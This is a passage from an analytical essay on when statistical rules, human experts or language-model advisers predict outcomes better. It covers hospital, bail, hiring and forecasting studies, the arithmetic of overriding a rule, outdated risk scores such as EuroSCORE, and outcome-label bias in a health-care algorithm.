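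A model's accuracy on one question is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In the earlier version, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of any model for identifying deaths from discharge summaries, but its AUROC for readmission from the same summaries was 0.58, not much better than chance. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) found similar unevenness across 316 tasks from 31 datasets. In many of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC above 0.9 on one question and below 0.5 on another. Models' own estimates of how well they would do were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

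More information could also make predictions worse. For readmission, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.86 with the notes alone, 0.66 with the measurements alone and 0.74 with both. A well-designed formula would give the measurements little weight if they added nothing. GPT-5 apparently overweighted them, much as Goldberg's psychologists misweighted their questionnaire scales.

Five clinicians reviewed explanations from the best model for each task. In 17 of 60 false alarms, at least one clinician found that the model had relied on a wrong or invented fact, such as a disease the patient did not have. Explanations of readmission predictions based on notes scored lowest, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, even though the predictions were good. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that an override is right, and an override can be right even when its explanation is flawed.

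### When there are few past cases

A hospital may have records of only a few dozen patients with a rare disease or on a new treatment. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, simulated this situation with data on sepsis, stomach cancer and leukemia. They drew 10, 20 or 50 patients from each dataset and used their records to train five kinds of statistical model. They put the same records, including outcomes, into the prompts of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. All the models then predicted outcomes for 400 other patients, and the researchers repeated the procedure with nine different training groups.

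With 10 training patients, the language models had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94. The statistical models needed 50 patients to do about as well. The language models' advantage was statistically significant with 10 or 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, and with 10 for leukemia. Their results also depended much less on which patients were in the training group, because prior knowledge reduced the variance that makes formulas fitted to small samples unreliable.

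The researchers confirmed this by hiding what the data meant. They replaced "creatinine" with "C1", converted the values to a neutral scale and called the outcomes 0 and 1. All the statistical patterns remained intact, but the language models' advantage disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage in Boston, where GPT-4o with examples identified deaths with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best statistical model trained on ten patients. They did not find this advantage for Covid-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China, where boosted trees trained on ten patients reached 0.99, leaving almost no room for improvement.

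A formula fitted to ten patients is fairly easy to beat. The sepsis data had 20 inputs, so by Dawes's rule of thumb, fitted weights would need 300 to 400 patients to outperform equal weights. Choosing the inputs and signs for an equal-weight rule requires the kind of knowledge that the language models could no longer use when "creatinine" was relabeled "C1". Bigan and Dufour did not test an equal-weight rule, so their results cannot show whether a language model's free-form judgment adds anything to one. Both work at the firm TinyPred and may have a commercial interest in predictions from small samples.

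### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

ChatGPT ranked the patients with brain bleeds quite well, but its probabilities were much too high. Kuo did not test calibration formally and warns against reading the results as direct evidence of miscalibration. The published hit rates at two cut-offs are enough to check it, though. For the plainest of the four prompts, they work out to these numbers, give or take a patient:

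| ChatGPT's probability of death | Patients | Deaths | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 | 2% |
| 50% to 85% | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| 86% or more | 149 | 65 | 44% |

Patients with higher predicted probabilities of death did die more often. But if the probabilities in the bottom row had been calibrated, at least 128 of the 149 patients would have died, and only 65 did. A family told that a patient had a 90 percent chance of dying would have been badly misinformed.

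If a predicted risk of 50 percent or more counts as a prediction of death, ChatGPT was right about 64 percent of the patients. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80 percent, and the boosted trees were right for 88 percent. Across Kuo's four differently worded prompts, the number of the same patients ChatGPT gave at least a 50 percent chance of dying ranged from about 190 to 300, although its AUROC hardly changed.

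Brown and colleagues' results show that a model can rank patients poorly and still get a good Brier score. In the Boston test, GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random, yet its Brier score of 0.06 was far better than GPT-4's 0.219. This must be because few patients needed intensive care. A predictor that cannot tell patients apart scores at least $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the base rate, so a score of 0.06 is possible only if $q$ is about 6 percent or less. GPT-3.5 could get that score by giving nearly everyone a very low probability. GPT-4 could tell patients apart slightly, but giving all of them the base rate would have produced a much better Brier score. In Nashville, GPT-4's 0.251 was no better than answering 50 percent every time, which always scores 0.25.

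Zambrano Chaves and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest model in any of these clinical studies, how long patients with five kinds of cancer would live. They compared its predictions with those of random survival forests, which average many decision trees, in two large groups of patients. For prostate cancer in one group, the language model's average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 years for the forest. But it was worse at predicting which patients would live longer. It scored 0.75 on the concordance index, which extends the idea of AUROC to survival times, while the forest scored 0.82. The language model scored lower than the forest on this index for every cancer in both groups.

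The language model's estimates may thus be about as useful as the forest's to a patient who asks how long they have, though both can be wrong by years. A hospital that wants to find its highest-risk patients should prefer the forest. GPT-5.6-Sol also tended to underestimate survival over longer periods, and its survival curves failed most calibration tests. (The paper's results section reports that they failed for every cancer, while its discussion excepts two cancers in one group.)

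Random variation explains little of this error. When the researchers asked the same questions three times, the estimates for a typical patient varied by only about a quarter of a year, so averaging repeated answers would not have helped much.

### Neglect of base rates

Many of the errors in these studies may have occurred simply because nobody told the model how common the outcome was. They resemble what psychologists call base-rate neglect, in which people know the rate but ignore it when judging a particular case. In the power-outage study, the prompt described the event as an unusually large spike in outages but didn't mention that only one period in 20 had one. With a 12-hour forecast, GPT-4o caught 82 percent of the periods with a spike but raised about six false alarms for every correct one.

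Ren and colleagues found this kind of error in many subjects. They plotted the models' probabilities against actual frequencies. For many datasets, the whole curve lay above or below the line of perfect calibration, so the probabilities were consistently too low or too high. The probabilities often reflected which facts made an outcome more likely, but not how common the outcome was. More extreme probabilities still tended to be more reliable, especially on tasks where the models ranked cases well.

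The predictions for Tongji Hospital are an extreme example. In the earlier version of their benchmark, Zhu and colleagues asked language models how many more days each Covid-19 patient would spend there. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.6 days on average and DeepSeek-V3 by 13.8, although the average stay was about a week. With a more detailed prompt, both were wrong by about 18 days. Boosted trees trained on ten patients were wrong by 4.1 days. Guessing one week for every patient would almost certainly have been more accurate than using the language models.

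Supplying a language model with the base rate may not be enough to correct its probabilities. Bigan and Dufour's example patients had roughly the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset, so the prompt contained a rough base rate, yet the models' probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1. This is closer to true base-rate neglect, although the researchers derived the probabilities from how strongly the model favored one answer over the other, rather than asking it for a percentage. Misleading examples can make predictions worse. One of Kuo's prompts, in which all the sample patients had died, produced the most false alarms.

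Correcting the probabilities afterward worked better. Bigan and Dufour used the training patients' outcomes to convert the raw probabilities into realistic ones, which brought the Brier scores close to those of the best statistical models. The conversion leaves the ranking of patients largely unchanged, so it can correct the scale of the probabilities but not a poor ranking. It also requires recorded outcomes, and with so few patients, the quality of the correction varied considerably between training groups.

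### Forecasting world events

Questions about politics or business rarely come with thousands of similar past cases, so there is often no fitted formula to compare with. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, took 150 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites, all about events after the language models' training data ended. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with the question alone and then with up to ten news excerpts from before the question's date. The table averages the four models' shares of correct answers:

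| Subject (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Without news, the models had no real skill in finance or sports, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Their success in geopolitics is harder to interpret because dramatic events seldom happen by a given deadline, so always answering "no" might have done just as well. Karkar and Chopra did not compare the models with that baseline. Some of the Brier scores they report cannot be right. A forecaster who is right on 88 percent of questions can score no worse than 0.34, but GPT-4.1's score for geopolitics is 0.40.

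News made the models more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 64 to 62 percent, though GPT-5 improved from 94 correct answers to 99. With only 25 questions per subject, some of the differences are probably due to chance, but the models' written reasoning shows how particular mistakes arose.

One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no, citing precedent and political obstacles. Given headlines that such an increase was likely, it answered yes, but the tariffs did not rise that far. Someone using base rates would have asked how often threatened tariffs take effect by a particular date. Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. The model correctly treated MATS as an academic program until it was given news about the Mid-America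 Trucking Show, then changed its answer to no.

The models in that study all date from 2025. Other research compares models with human forecasters. In an early tournament, GPT-4 did worse than the combined forecasts of the human participants, as Karkar and Chopra note. Later systems that look up evidence and reason about it have come close to human accuracy on selected sets of questions, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026). That closeness doesn't show how far these systems beat a naive guess, since that also depends on how well the people did.

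These results do not apply to forecasting a series of numbers, such as monthly sales. Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not show that language models forecast such series more accurately than specialized models do. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. They also warn that tests on past events can overstate the accuracy of a language model whose training data included the outcomes. Live tests avoid this problem by using events that have not happened yet.

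### Which predictor leads

A language model is most likely to beat the available baseline when the important facts are in written notes or when there are too few past cases to fit a formula.

| Data | Past cases | Baseline | More accurate predictor | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | A thousand or more | Well-built statistical model | Statistical model, in ranking and usually in calibration | Strong: several hospitals and one power grid, though not with the newest language models |
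| Measurements | 10 to 20 | Formula fitted to those cases | Language model in ranking, but its probabilities need correction | Moderate: most datasets agree, but no test against equal weights |
| Notes from the first day in the hospital | Thousands | Older language model trained for the task | Perhaps the newer language model | Weak: one test with 20 deaths |
| Discharge summaries, to predict readmission | Thousands | Older language model trained for the task | Newer language model, though not every one | Moderate: a large gap, but one hospital |
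| Descriptions of cancer patients | Thousands | Random survival forest | Forest in ranking, with average errors often similar | Moderate: five cancers in two groups of patients, but one language model |
| Questions about world events | Few close matches | Human forecasters | People over GPT-4, with later systems coming close | Moderate: for the later systems, only selected sets of questions |
| Questions about world events | Few close matches | Always answering "no", or a base rate | Unknown | None: Karkar and Chopra did not make this comparison |

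## When one case justifies departing from the rule

Language models did best with written notes, which contain facts that a short score leaves out. Such a fact is also the strongest reason to override a rule, but Meehl set demanding conditions for doing so.

### The professor with a broken leg

In Meehl's broken-leg case, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but he is in a hip cast. The formula may use his age, occupation and past habits, but hip casts are so rare that nobody thought to include them.

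Grove and Meehl argue that such rare facts matter. Each one affects very few people, but there are many different ones, and together they may affect a sizable share of cases. For example, one parolee may be terminally ill and another about to leave the country.

The example is so convincing, they argue, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast stays home, so both the fact and its implication are nearly certain. Predictions about behavior rarely offer either kind of certainty. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner is remorseful may be wrong about the remorse, or about how much remorse reduces reoffending.

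Meehl also required a record of how the person's earlier exceptions turned out. In a passage Recht quotes, Meehl wrote of the clinician that "we can check up on him actuarially". If the table did better than the clinician when he felt surer than usual, Meehl advised ignoring him.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose that a rule makes yes-or-no predictions and that a judge reverses a share *f* of them. Let *a* be the share of the reversed predictions that were right. The judge's accuracy equals the rule's wherever the judge leaves the prediction alone. In the reversed cases, the judge is right whenever the rule was wrong, which is a share 1 − *a*. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

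$$f\,[(1-a) - a] = f(1-2a)$$

Reversing the rule's predictions raises accuracy only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases. When the judge reverses 10 percent of predictions, accuracy falls by four percentage points if the rule was right in 70 percent of those cases and rises by four points if it was right in 30 percent.

A judge who reverses some of a rule's predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of those predictions were wrong, which is hard to achieve against a good rule. If a rule is right in 80 percent of cases, reversing 10 percent of its predictions at random would lower accuracy from 80 to 74 percent. To gain anything, the judge has to find errors at more than 2.5 times the rate of chance, because only a fifth of the predictions are wrong overall. If the rule is right 90 percent of the time, the judge has to do more than five times as well as chance.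 Weak rules are easier to improve on. Burgess's parole score was right for about 76 percent of the men at its better cut-off, so a judge would need to find its errors at only about twice the rate of chance.

Grove and Meehl use experts' overall accuracy to infer how often they were right when they disagreed with a rule. If experts had usually been right in those cases, they would have been more accurate than the rule overall. In most studies they were not, so they cannot have been right in more than about half of their disagreements with the rule.

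But an expert can disagree with a rule without having noticed anything special. Many disagreements arise because the expert weights the same facts badly or inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Here is an invented example:

| Reason for the disagreement | Share of all cases | Rule right in these cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare, decisive fact | 3% | 20% | +1.8 points |
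| Poor or inconsistent weighting | 17% | 65% | −5.1 points |
| Both together | 20% | 58% | −3.3 points |

This expert does worse than the rule. A supervisor who banned only the overrides based on rare facts would widen the gap to 5.1 points. If the expert overrode the rule only because of such facts, the result would be 1.8 points better than the rule alone. Grove and Meehl favored this kind of policy, with a high threshold for overriding, if research showed that such overrides help. In 1996, they knew of no study of the question.

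Some researchers would allow no overrides. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, quote a 1998 book on violent offenders that calls for "the complete replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods". They themselves want probation officers to keep some discretion, partly because of rare events, though they concede that justice officials tend to concentrate on information that does not predict behavior. Which policy is more accurate depends on whether officers can tell a decisive fact from an ordinary difference of opinion, and a ban is better if they cannot.

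### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even point is one half only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing an event and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Changing a "no" to a "yes" is worthwhile if

$$a < \frac{C_m}{C_m + C_f}$$

where *a* is again the share of the changed predictions that were right. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, changing "no" to "yes" pays off even when the rule was right in almost 90 percent of those cases. Changing "yes" to "no" pays off only if the rule was right in fewer than 10 percent.

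Dutch doctors admitted 67 patients with low HEART scores. Only seven of them had too little blood reaching the heart, so 60 of these overrides were wrong if we simply count errors. Even so, if the doctors were acting on their own judgment, the admissions were worthwhile as long as failing to admit one patient with this condition is worse than about nine unnecessary admissions.

However, a rule's designers may already have allowed for the harm of a missed case when they chose the cut-off. A doctor who then admits extra patients because a missed heart attack is terrible counts that harm twice. If the designers underestimated the harm, the hospital should change the cut-off for everyone.

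People also override rules because they disagree with the purpose of the decision. Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment tool that would have led to longer sentences for young people if followed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that the judges systematically departed from the tool's recommendations, which limited this effect. The judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Neither finding shows whether the judges predicted crime better or worse than the tool.

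### Changing the probability instead of the verdict

An adviser that reports probabilities can take account of a new fact without reversing the prediction. It starts with the rule's odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the fact is among people with each outcome:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{rule's odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{no event})}$$

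A parolee has six points on Burgess's score, and his file contains a letter promising him a steady job. The score puts his chance of violating parole at 67 percent, or odds of about 2 to 1. If 20 percent of violators had such a letter, compared with 40 percent of men who kept their parole, the likelihood ratio is one half, and his odds of a violation fall to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The letter improves his prospects, but it does not justify a confident forecast of success.

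If the true rate for men like him is 50 percent, keeping the forecast at 67 percent adds about 0.03 to the Brier score. An adviser who lowered it to 10 percent because of the letter would add 0.16. In this case, overreacting to the letter adds more than five times as much error as ignoring it.

The same formula defines "nearly decisive" exactly. A fact pushes the movie forecast from 90 percent to below 50 percent only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when the professor stays home as on Fridays when he goes out. A hip cast easily meets that standard, but a mild cold probably does not.

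The adviser has to estimate the likelihood ratio from people with the same score, or it may count the same information twice. Burgess's score already includes a man's work record, so if employers mostly promise jobs to men who have worked steadily before, the letter adds less than it appears to.

The adviser will often have to guess the ratio, which is a reason to move only part of the way from the score. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1990 business study in which Blattberg and Hoch recommended a forecast of "50% model and 50% manager", because the managers knew things that were not in the models. Averaging limits the damage from a bad guess. If an adviser's own forecast for the parolee is 10 percent, averaging it with the score's 67 percent gives about 39 percent. That adds only 0.013 to the Brier score, less than ignoring the letter would.

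### What happened when bail judges overrode an algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges. But a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation and overrides it only occasionally might do better than a judge or an algorithm alone.

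Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined how judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law directed the judges to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A points score based on facts such as age and criminal record placed each defendant in one of six risk levels for new crimes, and the algorithm recommended detention for the highest level. The judges received the score in a report that also contained facts not used in the score, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. They overrode 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54 percent of those it would have detained.

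Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people, so the researchers held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those 83 with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

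Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so more lenient judges had released similar people. The researchers used those outcomes to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They got similar results with several estimation methods, and when they considered missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately.

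On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. That is roughly 750 additional cases of misconduct in a dataset of about 31,000 releases. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

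The main difference between the better judges and the others seems to have been how they used facts outside the score. To check this, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the score's inputs alone, much as Goldberg had built formulas to imitate psychologists. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional facts must have helped them, while the other judges did worse than the model of their decisions.

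In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After handling a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence about what distinguishes the better judges only suggestive, because the sample was small.

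A court could hardly have identified these six judges in advance, since experience did not distinguish them from the others. It would have needed a record of their overrides, as Meehl proposed.

### Hiring managers, radiologists and baseball fans

Managers' exceptions to a hiring test also seem to have made matters worse. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that adopted an online test for jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, with half of workers leaving within about 99 days. On average, workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*,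 relying on the test increased the average length of employment by about 15 percent.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. If the 445 managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, their workers left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. The managers do not seem to have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but work faster, because exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour at the firms that measured it.

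This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned the job down appears in the data to have made an exception. The study also compares managers, so it cannot show how many individual exceptions were good.

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Abaluck and colleagues examined doctors who departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures. They also cite a 2023 study in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions. On average, the predictions made correct decisions more likely only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

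Expertise can encourage people to override a rule when they shouldn't. In a 1986 experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, Hal Arkes and others asked people which of two baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award. They told everyone, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Experts and nonexperts both averaged fewer, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

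*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a broader review of research on human oversight, similarly concludes that people often discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones, and that their decisions about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong.

### Whether a language model is better placed

An AI adviser has some advantages over a busy judge. It can read the whole file in every case, including the notes that a formula ignores, and look for the same facts each time. It can also draw on knowledge of everyday life. No actuarial table covers hip casts and movie theaters, but a language model has almost certainly learned from its training text that people in hip casts rarely go out. As Recht points out, language models can now process detailed health records, so machines can use much more information than they could when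 Meehl wrote.

Additional information is most clearly an advantage when the rule omits something important. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system. But they add that a newer version, APACHE-III, later predicted survival better than such doctors did. A later review found that doctors predicted better than scoring systems in the first 24 hours, so it remains unsettled which is more accurate in intensive care. An adviser's advantage may be temporary if the rule's designers can add the missing information.

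Additional information can also fail to improve predictions. Dawes and colleagues report a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers met each prisoner and had reports from prison staff and a case analyst. Their ratings correlated at most 0.06 with failure on parole in the following year. A formula using only the type of offense, past convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. That is still weak, and the researchers could follow only people who got parole, but the interviewers' additional information evidently did not help them much.

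A longer file also gives a language model more chances to make an unwarranted exception, because almost every life includes something unusual and a fluent model can turn it into a reason to depart from the rule. Robyn Dawes encountered this problem on the graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon, which had decided to automatically reject applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He secretly passed along to his colleagues rejected applicants who seemed to have some special strength. They rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for every such applicant there was another above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

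A rough calculation shows that an adviser can make only a few false exceptions before it becomes less accurate than the rule. Suppose that 1 percent of files contain a decisive fact and that the adviser finds 90 percent of them. The rule is right in only 5 percent of those cases and in 80 percent of the others. If the adviser also wrongly sees a decisive fact in 5 percent of the ordinary files, it will override the rule in about 6 percent of all cases, and only 15 percent of those overrides will be justified. The justified overrides add 0.8 percentage points to the adviser's accuracy, and the others subtract 3.0. Overriding improves accuracy overall only if the adviser mistakes less than 1.4 percent of ordinary files for exceptions.

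The fact that seems to justify departing from the rule may be false. Language models, for example, have raised false alarms about hospital patients based on wrong or invented facts. The file can also be misleading even when the adviser reads it accurately. A friend of the parolee may have written the letter promising him a job, and a user who dislikes the rule's prediction can choose which circumstances to mention.

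Studies that compare language models' own predictions with those of statistical models cannot show how well a model overrides a rule. A model that is less accurate than the rule on average could still improve on it by overriding it only in a few well-chosen cases. Conversely, if a model and a rule are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so following the model whenever they disagree gains nothing. To test overrides directly, researchers would run an experiment like the bail study, in which they show the model the rule's prediction, let the model change it, and compare both versions with the outcomes. Until someone does this for a particular adviser and a particular prediction, there is no direct evidence of whether that adviser's overrides improve on the rule.

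### A test for a warranted override

These arguments suggest five requirements for reversing a rule's prediction in a single case:

1. The rule does not already use the fact, either directly or through something closely related to it.
2. Someone can confirm the fact from a document or an observation, without relying on a general impression of the person.
3. The fact is strong enough to move the rule's probability across the cut-off, which should already reflect the costs of each kind of error.
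4. The adviser would give the fact the same weight in every other file that contained it.
5. The adviser's earlier overrides of this kind did better than the break-even point. If there is no such record, the link between the fact and the outcome must be about as certain as the link between a hip cast and staying home.

The professor's broken leg meets the first four requirements, and it meets the fifth even without a record. A board member's sense that a prisoner is remorseful does not meet the second. The parolee's job letter might meet the second if someone called the employer, but it would lower his risk only from 67 to 50 percent, and nobody has counted how such letters turn out. An adviser should therefore give the officer the score's 67 percent as its prediction, mention the letter separately, and explain that a confirmed job would probably lower the risk, though nobody has measured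 by how much.

The necessary record is not hard to keep. Grove and Meehl suggest that a trainee or a supervised clerk could tally a clinic's predictions and compare them with outcomes after a few hundred cases. Whenever an AI adviser's prediction differs from the rule's, a program could save both predictions and the adviser's stated reason.

The record would also show how often the adviser overrides the rule. No fixed percentage is right, since facts that are each rare can be common in total, but an adviser that reverses half of a rule's detention recommendations, as the bail judges did, is unlikely to be finding a broken leg each time. If overrides for one reason keep turning out to be right, the rule probably needs to change to account for it.

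## When the rule itself is a poor guide

An override corrects one prediction at a time, but some rules have a fault that affects a whole class of cases, such as everyone who has surgery after methods improve, or everyone who has trouble getting to a doctor. Searching each file for an exception is a poor remedy for such a fault. The adviser instead has to decide whether the rule is a sensible starting point.

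### Outdated and transferred rules

An actuarial rule relies on new cases turning out much as similar old cases did. For example, EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, became less accurate as death rates fell. Researchers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, 4.1 percent of patients died in the hospital, while the score predicted 5.6 percent. By the end, 2.8 percent died, while the score predicted 7.6 percent, nearly three times the actual rate.

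The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on patients with more of the score's risk factors. Deaths fell anyway, presumably because surgery and aftercare had improved. A patient who relied on the score in 2011 might have refused an operation that was much safer than the score indicated. A hospital with average results would have looked excellent if it compared its deaths with the score's predictions.

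The simplest remedy is recalibration, which keeps the rule's weights but adjusts its probabilities to match recent outcomes. For the last of these patients, that would mean multiplying everyone's odds of death by about 0.35:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{score's odds} \times \frac{0.028/0.972}{0.076/0.924} \approx \text{score's odds} \times 0.35$$

A predicted risk of 20 percent would become about 8 percent, but the patients would stay in the same order.

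EuroSCORE's developers fitted a new version, EuroSCORE II, to 22,381 patients from 43 countries. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* compares the two versions at one hospital, where 3.65 percent of patients died. The old version predicted 6.60 percent and the new one 3.51 percent. *Is the EuroSCORE II reliable to estimate operative mortality among octogenarians?* covers 7,161 patients, among whom deaths came to 77 percent of the number the old version predicted and 110 percent of the number the new one predicted. The old version was least accurate for patients aged 80 or over, whose deaths came to 62 percent of the number it predicted.

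The update did not work equally well everywhere. *Designing a cardiac surgery mortality risk model with spanish population* reports that 7.2 percent of 1,302 Spanish patients treated between 2011 and 2014 died, while EuroSCORE II predicted 5.6 percent. A model built from data on earlier Spanish patients predicted 8.3 percent, which was only slightly closer.

A rule's probability estimates often become inaccurate before its ranking of cases does. Researchers built several models to predict kidney injury from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance until 2012. Their AUROC, which measures how well they ranked patients by risk, stayed near 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This happened to both neural networks and simpler formulas, so a more elaborate rule would not have prevented the problem.

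Using a score can also make it less accurate. If doctors give extra care to the patients it marks as high-risk, fewer of them will have the outcome it predicts. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* gives this as one reason to keep updating a score for patients with suspected heart attacks. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

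A rule can lose as much accuracy when it is moved to a new place as it does over years of use. The Framingham score, which predicts coronary heart disease, was built from data on residents of a Massachusetts town. In ten years, 8.0 percent of the Framingham men developed the disease, compared with 1.5 percent of men in a large Chinese study, according to *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea*. The original formula greatly overestimated risk in China, but it became substantially more accurate when researchers replaced the Framingham averages for risk and risk factors with Chinese ones.

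A large sample does not protect against this problem. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a US pretrial risk score based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the original sample, so courts detained too many people. The paper also describes Epic's sepsis detection tool. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers later measured 0.63. Recalibration cannot fix that failure, because the tool ranked patients poorly.

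An AI adviser can look up when and where a rule was last tested, and whether a newer version exists. If only the rule's probabilities are in doubt, the adviser can still use it to rank people and warn that the percentages may be wrong. The adviser's own estimates would be a poor substitute, because language models' predictions were badly calibrated in several hospital studies.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

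A rule can be up to date and well calibrated and still predict the wrong outcome. Developers have to build the rule around a recorded outcome, which may differ from the one that matters. For example, a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records contain arrests.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care over the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital.

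The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attribute to obstacles such as poor transportation, distrust of the health system and discrimination. The health system treated this lower predicted spending as lower need.

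To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained new models on different outcomes and looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk:

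| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on all the outcomes, so an ordinary accuracy check would have found little wrong with any of them. Yet the choice of which outcome to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced the bias by 84 percent.

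This problem also affects how to interpret the many studies in which formulas beat experts. Those studies scored both on recorded outcomes, such as supervisors' ratings of employees. If the ratings were biased, a formula fitted to them would have reproduced the bias and scored higher for it, while an expert who judged the employees' work correctly would have scored lower.

### Whether language models choose the right target

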